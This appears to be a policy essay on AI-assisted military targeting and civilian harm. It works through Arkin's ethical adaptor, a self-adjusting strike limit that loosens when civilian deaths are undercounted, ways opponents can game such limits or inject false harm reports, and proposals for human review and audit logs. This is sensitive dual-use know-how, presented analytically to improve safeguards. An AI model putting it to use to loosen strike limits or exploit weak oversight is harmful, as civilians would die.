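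The assistant would also lack much of the relevant history. Because the Pentagon abandoned its planned database of harm records, the assistant cannot show a planner how often similar strikes have killed civilians. It also cannot supply facts that the military never collected, so reading the coalition's files on Mosul faster would have produced the same undercount.

### Whether anyone would notice a pattern

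Faster targeting allows more strikes, and more strikes mean more mistakes unless the error rate falls. More mistakes should make their common causes easier to spot, but only if someone examines enough of them.

Suppose that a force carries out 13,000 strikes, roughly the number of targets hit in the first month in Iran, and that an outdated record spoils one strike in a hundred. That makes 130 bad strikes. If investigators examine 50 strikes at random, the chance that they find at least two of the bad ones, the minimum for suspecting a pattern, is:

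1 − 0.99⁵⁰ − (50 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁹) ≈ 0.09

The investigators would miss the pattern about nine times in ten. Doubling the number of strikes would double the bad ones to 260, but the investigators' chance of finding the pattern would stay at 9 percent, because it depends on how many strikes they examine. If they examined 500, it would rise to 96 percent. Software that let the same staff review ten times as many strikes could therefore be very valuable, if each review was good enough to reveal an outdated record.

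Central Command was far below those numbers, with too few investigations to reveal a pattern. According to The Intercept, Admiral Cooper knew in May of one active civilian casualty investigation from the use of 13,629 munitions.

Investigators can use outside reports to find the likeliest mistakes instead of choosing strikes at random. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran, and it cites a New York Times report of damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare institutions. Those sites would have been obvious places to look for other outdated entries. If Cooper was right that only the Minab strike was American, the other 38 cases would not show anything about the American database. But investigators who check only whose weapon was used cannot learn why a target was on the list.

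Larry Lewis told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that merely copied existing tasks could speed up such errors. He thought that whether a human or a machine made the decision mattered less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". He added that militaries do not get AI tools with features to prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

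## Could a targeting system revise its own restraint rules from harm data?

Software that helps choose targets could use records of past strikes to change its own limits on force. A few staff at ISAF's headquarters did something similar, slowly, with a spreadsheet. How well software could do this depends on which part of the work it takes over.

The simplest revision is to adjust a threshold in an existing rule, such as lowering the estimated number of civilian deaths at which a strike needs a general's approval. Proposing a new rule is harder, because someone has to notice a kind of harm that the existing rules leave out. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) gives an example from Afghanistan. After McChrystal's 2009 directive, aircrews took more care over compounds, but several air strikes still hit gatherings in the open. Analysts found the pattern in the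 incident records, and later guidance covered it.

Changing the purpose of the rules is harder still. McChrystal did this when he treated civilian deaths as a military loss and added them up across the whole campaign. He could not have reached this view from casualty records alone, because a commander who cared only whether each strike was lawful could have read the same records and changed nothing.

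### Arkin's ethical adaptor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues produced an early design for adjusting limits automatically. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes it alongside a simpler program, the ethical governor, which sits between an armed robot's control software and its weapons. The governor checks each proposed attack against prohibitions in the law of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks any attack that breaks one. In one simulation, an uncrewed aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked an attack because the cemetery counted as a protected cultural site.

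The governor applies the same rules however many people the robot has killed, but the ethical adaptor restricts the robot after it has done harm. Before each strike the robot estimates civilian casualties and damage to buildings, and afterwards it compares the estimate with what its sensors or nearby troops have found. If the harm exceeds the estimate by more than a set margin, the adaptor adds points to a running score. The designers call this score guilt, though they stress that the robot feels nothing. The score cannot fall during a mission, and the robot loses each class of weapon when the score passes that class's cut-off, which is lowest for the most destructive weapons.

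In the designers' own example, a robot drops a guided bomb and expects no civilian harm. Ground troops then find two dead civilians, and the robot detects a badly damaged building. Each death adds one point, the underestimate of casualties adds 50, and the underestimate of damage adds 25. The adaptor multiplies the sum by 0.75 because the mission is of medium importance:

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 50 + 25) = 57.75

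That is enough to disable the guided bombs. The robot continues with missiles, harms more civilians at its next target and reaches the maximum score of 100. It then cannot use any weapons until an operator overrides the adaptor or people review the mission.

Arkin and colleagues say they chose these weights arbitrarily, but the example still shows how much the score depends on the formula. Nearly all the points come from the wrong estimates rather than the deaths. A strike that killed ten civilians after the software had predicted ten would add nothing unless an operator complained. On a mission of high importance, the multiplier falls to 0.5, and the strike in the example would score only 38.5. If no troops had been nearby to find the bodies, the robot would have recorded only the damaged building, for a score of 18.75.

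The adaptor therefore adjusts a threshold in one direction, for one robot, until the mission ends. The design also included a review after each mission that could add new prohibitions, but the team had not built it. Arkin's *Moral Emotions for Robots* reports results only from simulation, and the US Army Research Office funded the work.

Some of the later work moved away from weapons. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes a version of the governor that monitors how people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers treat each other. Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019), in *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, set out a project on what a robot should do when ethical theories recommend different actions. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) returns to the running score. Its framework adds up a machine's departures from acceptable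 behaviour over time and lets people audit the total as it grows. This would suit a commander worried about the cumulative harm from a hundred lawful strikes, but the total would still depend on somebody recording that harm.

Palantir's current tools leave such adjustments to people. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes one tool that searches for schools, hospitals and homes near a target. Users set the search distance, pick the data to search and decide how many checks to run. With a small technical change, the software could widen that distance by itself after a month of high civilian harm.

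### A limit that moves the wrong way

Suppose an air force lets its software approve a strike when the estimated chance of killing a civilian is below 10 percent. Its commanders want no more than 1 percent of strikes to kill civilians. Each month the software moves the limit by half the gap between that target and the recorded rate:

new limit = old limit + ½ × (target rate − recorded rate)

Suppose 20 percent of strikes kill civilians, but the air force records only one in 31 of those strikes. The numbers come from The New York Times' investigation around Mosul, although nobody knows what share of deadly strikes the coalition missed. The recorded rate is then 20 ÷ 31, or about 0.65 percent, which is below the target. The software therefore raises the limit to about 10.2 percent, even though strikes are killing civilians twenty times as often as the commanders intended.

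One such step does little damage, but the formula adjusts in the same direction every month until the recorded rate reaches 1 percent. By then, 31 percent of strikes would be killing civilians. The table shows how the result depends on the records.

| Share of deadly strikes recorded | Recorded rate | Next month's limit | True rate at which the limit stops moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20% | 0.5% | 1% |
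| Half | 10% | 5.5% | 2% |
| One in 20 | 1% | 10% | 20% |
| One in 31 | 0.65% | 10.2% | 31% |

Recording more than one case in 20 would at least start the limit moving in the right direction, and an air force that knew what share it was recording could correct for the rest. But the share is usually unknown, and it can change. If the air force dismissed half its investigators and recorded half as many deadly strikes, the formula would count the drop as an improvement and loosen the limit faster, so officers who wanted a higher limit could get one by investigating less.

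People could detect the error with a modest survey. If they visited 100 strike sites chosen at random, they would expect to find civilian deaths at about 20 of them. The number would fall between roughly 12 and 28 in 95 of 100 such surveys, and even 12 percent is far above 0.65 percent. Khan and Gopal visited about 100 sites around Mosul.

Visits would be much harder behind enemy lines in a large war. Lewis and colleagues consider it infeasible to assess every incident in such a war and recommend using new methods and data to estimate overall harm. That estimate would be enough for this formula, which uses only a rate, but it would not show why people had died.

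Complete records would show a weakness in the rule. A collateral damage estimate is based on the assumption that the target is an enemy. In about half of the Afghan incidents that Lewis and Ilachinski describe, the troops had mistaken civilians for the enemy. If half the deadly strikes in the example hit misidentified people on empty roads, the estimated harm for those strikes would be close to zero, and they would pass almost any limit. The software would keep lowering the limit and refusing strikes near bystanders, but it would still approve attacks on misidentified civilians. The air force would need a different rule for how certain it must be of a target's identity.

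### Strikes that nobody makes

The software also gets no results from the strikes it refuses. If it refuses strikes with an estimated risk above 10 percent, there is no record of whether those estimated at 15 percent would have killed civilians 3 percent of the time or 40 percent. A bank likewise cannot observe whether the people it refused to lend to would have repaid.

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) explains that a system can learn the best policy from the results of its own decisions if it sometimes approves cases at random, but not if it applies a fixed cut-off. An air force using this method would bomb some houses it had judged too dangerous to civilians, to find out who died. The paper warns that society may not accept every such policy, and bombing houses for this purpose would be indefensible.

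*Optimistic Feasible Search for Closed-Loop Fair Threshold Decision-Making* (2025) addresses a similar problem in lending and criminal justice, where each decision changes later cases. Its method is designed to find the best single threshold while keeping violations of a constraint small. An air force using this method would have to decide how many deaths count as a small violation.

Sometimes people do find out what a strike would have done. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road and suspected a bomb. The crew moved to another angle and saw that the two were children. If crews logged such cases, the software would have some evidence about strikes that never happened.

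The evidence is usually less complete. In 2010 fighters were shooting at an American convoy from buildings in an Afghan town, and Houston Cantwell, an F-16 pilot, decided not to bomb the buildings. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the fire was doing little damage and that a gunship destroyed the firing positions 15 minutes later. He could see that the convoy had managed without his bombs, but he could not see how many townspeople he had spared.

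The consequences of holding back are even harder to record. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula told the magazine that restrictive rules once led American forces to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and he asked how many people died because of it. Nobody can answer that question, and a system that used only harm data would count the decision not to strike as a success.

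Decisions about where to look can distort the records further. *Addressing the Long-term Impact of ML Decisions via Policy Regret* (2021) cites research on police software that assigned patrols according to past crime records. The number of officers in a neighbourhood could quickly become far out of proportion to its real crime rate. An air force that sent its drones back to places where it had already recorded deaths would keep missing deaths elsewhere.

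### Consequences that arrive months later

Suppose the air force depends on a host government, as ISAF did. A strike in January kills a family. In March the local elders stop talking to patrols, and in July the government restricts foreign operations. By then the software has changed the limit six times, and nothing in its log connects the restrictions to the strike.

Slower changes would make the effects easier to separate, but if commanders held each limit for six months, they would get only two results a year, and the war would have changed in between. Researchers with years of data still disagree widely about how many attacks follow a civilian death, so engineers could not program in a known number. The political damage from a strike also depends on more than the number of dead. The Azizabad strike changed ISAF's relations with President Karzai, but the formula would count it as one deadly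 strike among many.

Some physical harm also takes time to appear. In *Leveraging Data to Reduce Civilian Harm during Military Operations in Populated Areas*, Morais Figueiredo and Lewis (2025) want armed forces to record both damage to infrastructure and the services people lose as a result. The example's formula would not count anyone who died weeks later for lack of those services.

### Opponents who learn the rule

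Fighters who work out the limit can move into crowded homes, where the estimated risk is too high for the software to approve a strike. Refused strikes add no deaths to the record. If the recorded rate stays below the target, the formula raises the limit each month until the software approves strikes on those homes.

Common learning methods handle this badly because they minimise external regret, the gap between what a program achieved and what the best single choice would have achieved against the same sequence of events. But the events would have been different under another limit, because the fighters would have gone somewhere else. Policy regret compares the program's results with what would have happened if it had made the other choice throughout. According to *Addressing the Long-term Impact of ML Decisions via Policy Regret*, adapted learning methods can keep policy regret low if the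 opponent has a bounded memory, meaning it reacts only to a limited number of past choices. That assumption may fit fighters who respond to last month's strikes better than it fits a movement that has studied its enemy for years.

Keeping the threshold secret, as ISAF did with its exact conditions for bombing houses, would slow the opponent down. But it would also lose one of the main advantages of a simple threshold, that outsiders can audit it.

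Opponents can also corrupt the records. Mahanty (2024), in a presentation on AI and civilian harm, listed false data injection and environmental manipulation among the ways AI can fail. If the air force makes 1,000 strikes a month, it records six or seven deadly ones, and five convincing false reports would push the total above the target of ten. The limit would then fall instead of rising. In this case the false reports would happen to move the limit in the right direction, but if a force's records were complete, they could block strikes that its troops needed.

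Filtering out doubtful reports more strictly is the obvious defence against enemy propaganda, but it could bring back the undercount that made the limit rise. American officials thought they were rejecting doubtful reports after Azizabad and again in Mosul, and they rejected true reports along with false ones.

### The case for automatic tightening

There are still good reasons to want automatic revision. ISAF's records had gaps, and its lessons often did not reach the people who needed them. A targeting system could store every estimate, image, dismissed warning and weapon release as it happened. Unlike human staff, software does not get tired, have a career to protect or leave after a year.

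Unlike McChrystal's directive, a revised limit in the software would also take effect everywhere at once, starting with each unit's next strike.

Fast feedback has worked when people supplied it. Lewis and Ilachinski report that analysts from their research group, CNA, checked each month what share of ISAF's operations had harmed civilians. In January 2011 the analysts saw the rate rising for several types of operation and alerted headquarters, which quickly changed its practices, and the rates fell again. Lewis and Ilachinski are describing their own organisation's success, and a rate may fall after a bad month by chance. The case is still a real precedent for the loop in the example, and it was better informed because the analysts also told headquarters what was causing the rise.

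AI could improve the records too. RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) proposed using large AI models, alongside human experts, to find signs of past or likely harm that people miss. A model could compare every local news report with the strike log, a job that fell to a tiny staff during the battle for Mosul.

Engineers could also use strike results to correct collateral damage estimates. In 2022 Lewis and Ilachinski noted that nobody calibrated the models behind these estimates against what strikes had done. If strikes with an estimated 5 percent risk of killing civilians do so 20 percent of the time, engineers can fix the estimate. That is better than lowering the limit, which would also block strikes whose risk was estimated accurately.

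Designers could let the software tighten a limit by itself but require a person to approve any loosening. In the example, the limit would stay at 10 percent instead of rising. This avoids the worst outcome, but strikes would still kill civilians at twenty times the target rate. An officer deciding whether to raise the limit would also see the false figure of 0.65 percent.

A limit that can only fall also reacts to bad luck. Take a force that makes 100 strikes a month, records everything, and is exactly on target, with a 1 percent chance that any strike kills a civilian. The chance of two or more deadly strikes in a month is:

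1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ − (100 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹) ≈ 0.26

The limit would fall in about one month in four for no good reason, and good months would never raise it again. If nothing else changed, it would drop from 10 percent to about 8 in a year. People would have to correct the drift, and if they got used to approving corrections, they might approve a dangerous one.

Tighter rules can increase civilian harm. According to Lewis and Ilachinski, ISAF's ban on warning shots did so overall. Software that tracked only the harm from warning shots would still have recorded the ban as a complete success.

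Rules that tightened automatically would also need an exception for self-defence, and the definition of hostile intent would then matter as much as it did in Afghanistan.

### Could software propose a new rule?

Ukraine's armed forces set up a group to track civilian casualties in 2018. Morais Figueiredo and Lewis report that its analysts linked certain mortars to a disproportionately high number of casualties. The analysts found that this was partly because troops needed less senior approval to fire these mortars than to fire other artillery. The armed forces then required approval from a higher level.

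Software could quickly find the link between weapon and casualties if someone had recorded the weapon. Finding the cause would also require a record of who had approved each use. Morais Figueiredo and Lewis suggest recording the weapon, the type of target, the circumstances, the infrastructure affected and the harm staff had predicted. Their list does not include the level of approval, so a database built from it alone might not have contained the explanation in Ukraine.

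In 2022 Lewis and Ilachinski thought that looking for tactical alternatives was too complex and open-ended for AI. Language models have since become much better at open-ended work and could now draft a plausible new rule from a file of incidents. Testing the rule is harder. For example, artillery crews traditionally aim their first rounds beyond the target, away from their own troops, and then correct back towards it. In a town, those first rounds may hit homes. Lewis and Ilachinski recommend that when no friendly troops are near, crews look for signs of civilians and aim the first rounds away from them. A model might generate the same rule, but harm data alone would not be enough to determine when the change would endanger friendly troops.

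### What better data cannot settle

Undercounting and badly calibrated estimates are data problems that enough investigators with access to the strike sites could largely fix. Better data would help less with strikes that were not made, since most of the missing information is about what would have happened if they had been. It would expose some false reports, but fighters could still change their tactics once they understood the rule.

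An article in Lawfare argues that the American military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm, and lacks only the institutional commitment. The argument is persuasive for the data failures, because the formula in the example is far simpler than anything in Maven and the Pentagon stopped paying for the database that could have supplied the formula's numbers.

However, data can't determine how much civilian harm is acceptable. Commanders in the example accepted civilian deaths in 1 percent of strikes. Records can show whether they met that limit, but not whether it should have been 5 percent or 0.1 percent. Israel's army reportedly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept in some strikes on Hamas members from one to 15, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A system that followed the new limit could have killed many more people without its records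 showing any error.

The weights in Arkin's adaptor involve the same kind of choice. One friendly casualty raises the score to its maximum, while a civilian death by itself adds one point. Arkin and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, might one day set many of the adaptor's numbers. But someone would first have to define the reward, and so decide how much a civilian's life counts relative to a soldier's.

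Morais Figueiredo and Lewis want commanders to set "red lines" for the total damage a campaign may do to civilians, even if every strike is lawful. Software could track that total more reliably than a headquarters staff and block further strikes once the total reached the limit. Commanders would then have to decide whether to stop fighting or raise the limit.

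## Who would revise the rules if machines chose the targets?

One worry about automated targeting is that it will remove the people who notice when a limit on civilian harm is wrong. The argument is that people who used force and saw its results revised the rules in the past. Automation would take away that experience, so the rules would stay as they were when the machines took over.

This depends on the historical claim that the revisions came from those people, and it assumes that nobody else could supply what they knew.

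### Moral deskilling

The best-known support for the argument comes from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Sociologists had used "deskilling" to describe how machinists' craft lost its value when factories bought automated tools. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) applied the idea to soldiers' moral skill, meaning their practical knowledge of when to use force, how much, and against whom.

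Vallor takes from Aristotle the view that people acquire this skill only by practising it. They need to make decisions, get some wrong, and hear from someone who already decides well. A soldier who watches a machine decide gets few of these chances. Vallor expected supervisors to oversee dozens or hundreds of machines at once, sometimes with a fraction of a second to veto a shot. To be fit to overrule a decision, a supervisor must have made many decisions of the same kind. The first supervisors might have had that practice before the machines arrived, but their successors would have no such experience.

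Vallor grants, for the sake of argument, that the machines might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. She still thinks something would be lost, because sound rules of engagement do not prevent disaster if nobody can apply them expertly. She was writing about soldiers' character, not about who revises the rules, but her concern extends naturally to revision, since a supervisor who cannot judge one strike well is unlikely to notice that a rule has been producing bad strikes.

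Others have since developed the idea. Ringquist and Thompson, instructors at the US Army's staff college, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026) that commanders who habitually defer to software may lose judgement even when the software makes their decisions more accurate. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) warns that AI agents could displace people from the most important decisions in targeting, including how to combine data from different sources. An officer who only approved the finished target would then practise the least informative step. *Will Algorithms Win Medals of Honor?* (2024) extends the concern to the character of military leaders and to how society sees its soldiers.

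Little of this has been measured. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that the work on moral deskilling consists mostly of conceptual and narrative reviews, and the quasi-experiment it describes took place in a classroom. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) is closer to the military case. It compares people from the US Military Academy with the general public in a hypothetical target identification task, with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. An experiment like this can show whether people defer to a machine today, but not whether ten years of deferring would damage an officer's judgement.

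### Does only war teach restraint?

In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014), Vallor accepts that technology might also improve people's moral skills, but writes that military virtues "cannot be acquired in the classroom, or even in a simulator". In *Tools of war and virtue* (2023), Hovd objects that if only war teaches these virtues, civilian legislators have no basis for judging what an army does. Hovd adds that most soldiers see far too little combat to form habits from it, so they must build on the character they already had.

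Hovd's example is Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who landed between advancing US troops and fleeing villagers during the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968. Thompson grew up in a family that valued integrity and denounced the racism around them in Georgia. Hovd also retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger whose sniper team was watching the Afghan border in 2004. A girl of five or six came towards them with some goats, acting as a lookout for the Taliban. She was a lawful target by Scharre's reading of the law, but nobody on the team suggested shooting her.

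Hovd is right about cases like these, since nobody needs combat experience to know that shooting the girl would be wrong. But a decent soldier who didn't know how people in Kandahar drive could still have shot the driver there who was arguing with his wife. Much of what troops learned in Afghanistan was factual knowledge like this, which they could pass on. According to the *Joint Civilian Casualty Study*, some units designed their own training in the country to show soldiers what normal behaviour looked like in their area.

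Hovd thinks the danger is greater at the level of the institution. A basketball player can become less valuable when the league changes its rules, even if his abilities stay the same. Similarly, drones reduced the money and training needed for air strikes and the risk to pilots, so governments could carry out more strikes. Each operator's job might look the same even as the campaign as a whole became harder to justify. Hovd therefore expects deskilling mainly among senior leaders, who answer for the whole campaign and also sign directives.

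### What experience contributed in Afghanistan

The Afghan record supports part of the argument from lost experience. McChrystal's directive worked only if a junior officer could decide what his general's intent meant at a particular farmhouse. Software would need that intent as a number or a definite rule. Troops also found alternatives to heavy force, such as snipers or "census" operations with Afghan soldiers. Air squadrons met weekly to review each use of their weapons, including those that had gone well.

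Much of this knowledge existed only in people's heads. If the soldiers who held their fire had gone home before the *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* team talked to them, nobody could have used their examples to improve a directive.

But the people who fired seldom revised the rules themselves. Generals wrote the directives, often after bereaved families, President Karzai or investigators had shown them a problem. Even small tactical lessons could come from people other than the soldiers involved. In one incident, soldiers beside a road signalled traffic to stop so that they could cross. One driver did not respond, and the soldiers escalated until they hurt a civilian. The study team pointed out that the soldiers could have let the car pass before crossing.

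People also learned slowly from experience. "We catch on fast after a long time," someone in Afghanistan told the team in April 2010, more than eight years into the war.

It is therefore too strong to say that practitioners made the revisions, but whoever wrote a rule needed someone who had been near the harm and could explain it. Kolenda learned why local men were fighting him because his troops could sit down with their elders. Automated targeting would end such contact only if the army also withdrew its people. In Mosul, officers and analysts still chose the targets, but the coalition knew little about whom it had killed because it had so few people on the ground. An army that used targeting software but kept patrols in the villages could learn more than the coalition did in Mosul.

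Automation could even preserve some experience better, because software can log every strike it declines. An investigator with that log would at least know where to ask.

### Who could replace the practitioner?

| Possible reviser | What they would know | Authority | Reason to tighten | Reason to loosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders supervising machines | The campaign's aims and what the system shows them | Can change limits quickly, within their superiors' rules | Deaths can cost them local or political support | They need targets and must protect their troops |
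| Casualty analysts | Patterns across many incidents | Can only advise | Their job is to find causes of harm | They may find rules that achieve nothing |
| Military lawyers | The law and the files of investigations | Advise on whether a strike is lawful | They want to prevent violations | The law permits more than a restraint rule does |
| Engineers and suppliers | How the software ranks targets and fails | Can change the software if the customer agrees | A scandal could damage the company | The customer is paying for speed |
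| Legislators | What the military and the press tell them | Can pass laws and control money | Public anger over civilian deaths | Public anger over dead soldiers |
| Outside investigators and affected communities | What happened on the ground | None over the force | They want the harm to stop | Residents may want protection from the enemy |

Only commanders have both the authority to act quickly and responsibility for the campaign. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) proposes a way to keep their judgement in use. A person would decide afresh each time whether to deploy a system whose workings its users cannot see, and a superior would take that decision away from any officer who lacked the judgement to make it. The paper concedes that commanders can exercise only so much judgement, and that those running a whole theatre may have none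 to spare for these decisions.

The proposal fits the growing agreement, described in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, that people may exercise their judgement before they deploy a weapon. But a commander who wisely decides to switch a system on still does not see the houses it hits, so he would need someone else to tell him that the limit was wrong. The combatant commanders who asked Hegseth in 2025 to keep civilian-protection staff seem to have understood this.

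Casualty analysts could revise the rules if they had good information. The *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* found that the work required knowledge of weapons, law, tactics, local culture and statistics, and that only a handful of people had all of it. Giving the problem to specialists in one of those subjects had not worked. The Pentagon had meanwhile assigned particular organisations to draw lessons about roadside bombs and friendly fire. Both kill the military's own people, which may explain why the Pentagon assigned organisations to them before it did so for civilian casualties.

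Analysts would not always recommend tighter rules. Kolenda and colleagues argue that better data on civilian harm would also help the military avoid restrictions that make it miss opportunities without protecting anyone. This gives commanders a reason to want analysts, but analysts who can't change the rules themselves still need a commander who will listen.

Military lawyers' investigation files contain some of the best evidence, but they rarely leave legal channels. Lawyers in Afghanistan told the study team that they were not the best people to identify and spread lessons. Their training also mainly covers whether an attack was lawful, while restraint rules concern lawful attacks. Some lawyers did more than judge lawfulness, including Colonel Rich Gross, who helped draft reforms for McChrystal.

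Engineers know things about an automated system that officers can't see, such as why it ranked an old record as highly as a new one. They may also change a rule without anyone calling it one, for example when they choose the program's labels. The *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* warned that the phrase "military-age male" implied that a man was a fighter, and that a vague description could lead someone to mistake a shovel for a weapon. An engineer's labels could build the same assumptions into the system for every user.

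Vallor doubts that engineers could replace soldiers as experts in restraint, because textbooks and legal briefs do not teach people to act well. This objection is weaker if the engineers only have to explain how the software fails. The harder problem is that they work for a supplier, and the military, as the customer, decides what to pay for. An engineer who thinks a warning is too easy to dismiss can propose a change, but the military may prefer the faster version.

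As Hovd's argument implies, legislators do not need to have fought to judge that too many civilians are dying. They can also make an office permanent and fund it, which no analyst can do. But they are slow and depend on what others disclose. Congress required a policy on civilian casualties in 2018 and got one five years later. A system that changes its limits every month would change them many times before legislators could respond.

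Outside investigators and local people often have information that others lack. The Afghan officials who checked targets at one American task force's headquarters knew about the political connections of the people and villages on its target list. In a few cases they also advised against telling the local police about an operation, because some officers were corrupt.

Local sources have their own interests, and rivals had given American troops false tips about Kolenda's future enemy. Residents also do not always want more restraint. Some units told the study team that Afghans had urged them to attack the Taliban, and that these Afghans felt unprotected when headquarters refused because civilians might die. Someone who revised the rules after hearing only from the families of the dead would miss that view.

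None of the six could replace the practitioner alone. Outside investigators can find out what happened, analysts can see whether it keeps happening, and engineers can explain the software's part in it. A commander then has to act on their findings, and legislators may have to make him do so. This can all still happen when targeting is automated, but someone has to arrange it, because a supervisor at a screen will not otherwise hear from an angry elder.

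### Investigations and open records

A force could require investigators to visit the sites of its strikes. Khan and Gopal's work around Mosul is good evidence that visits uncover deaths that video misses. Visits would also give some officers direct experience of what their weapons do, but they would expose investigators to the danger that troops in Afghanistan complained about. Visiting only a random sample of sites would reduce that risk, and local leaders sometimes went to see for themselves. Kolenda and colleagues also want investigators to accept evidence from civilians, private organisations and public sources, which would help where soldiers cannot go.

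Independent reviewers could have access to the targeting system's logs. They would need to see the estimate, the sources, any warning that a user dismissed, and the limit in force at the time. At least some records can be released quickly, since in 2010 the American air operations centre could find and declassify an aircraft's video within two hours of its landing. Militaries will object that opening the logs helps the enemy. Reviewers with security clearances could see the records that stay classified, though the public would then have to trust the reviewers.

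Logs do not record what a person was thinking, and soldiers say less when they fear punishment. Safety investigations in military aviation address this by giving witnesses legal protection so that they will speak accurately. ISAF's southern command tried something similar in late 2009, when it reviewed an incident between coalition and Afghan forces without seeking to punish anyone, although it could not offer legal protection. Its own staff judged the method quick and effective, based on that one case.

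Protected statements could make it harder to hold someone accountable when a victim's family wants punishment. Keeping the safety review separate from any criminal inquiry would help, as long as investigators could still gather their own evidence. Reviewers could also collect near misses, in which a strike almost killed civilians, as specialists in friendly fire already do. People have less to fear from describing these cases because nobody died.

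### Keeping officers in practice

Future commanders could spend a year or so assessing civilian harm before they supervise a targeting system. They would read files, speak to survivors, and learn how a home came to be approved as a target. The evidence that this would help is indirect and comes mainly from officers like Kolenda, who changed their minds after listening to Afghans. These postings would also take officers away from other work, and officers who move often can't build the broad expertise that casualty analysis requires, so they would need a permanent staff around them. Kolenda and colleagues recommended permanent civilian protection cells in 2016, and the 2022 action plan created similar teams before the Pentagon cut them.

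Ringquist and Thompson want officers to be trained not to rely too much on AI as they learn to use it. In Afghanistan, aircrews and air controllers took monthly tests on the rules of engagement, with invented scenarios meant to reinforce the habit of protecting civilians. Kolenda and colleagues recommend using simulations and reading to prepare leaders before combat. Vallor doubts that a simulation carries enough moral weight to form character. It could still teach an officer to ask how old a record is, which would have been useful at Minab.

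Vallor prefers to automate only where human judgement is consistently and gravely inadequate, and to leave people enough real decisions elsewhere to keep their skills. She also suggests using AI to give soldiers more information about a battlefield and feedback on their habits. The feedback would be valuable even if her theory is wrong. But if a machine would make fewer mistakes in the decisions reserved for people too, some civilians would die so that officers could stay in practice. That is hard to defend unless the practice saves more people later, and nobody has shown that it does.

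### Limits that expire

Thresholds could also have expiry dates. A commander might loosen a limit for 90 days, after which the stricter one would return unless a named officer renewed the change and gave reasons. The Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, issued in November 2012, is a partial precedent. Vallor notes that it was due to expire in ten years. The Pentagon replaced it in January 2023, two months after that deadline. The deadline may have prompted the review, although the technology had changed so much that officials would probably have revised the directive anyway.

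If a headquarters had 40 such limits, each lasting 90 days, its officers would have to make about 160 renewal decisions a year (40 × 365 ÷ 90), or three a week. With that workload, they might start approving renewals without much thought. A limit could also lapse in the middle of a battle, so commanders would need a way to extend it briefly.

Expiry dates would still have an advantage over the other arrangements, which all need staff and money to keep going. In 2025 officials let the civilian harm programme run down without a formal decision from Hegseth. If looser limits expired unless officials renewed them, the same inaction would tighten the rules.
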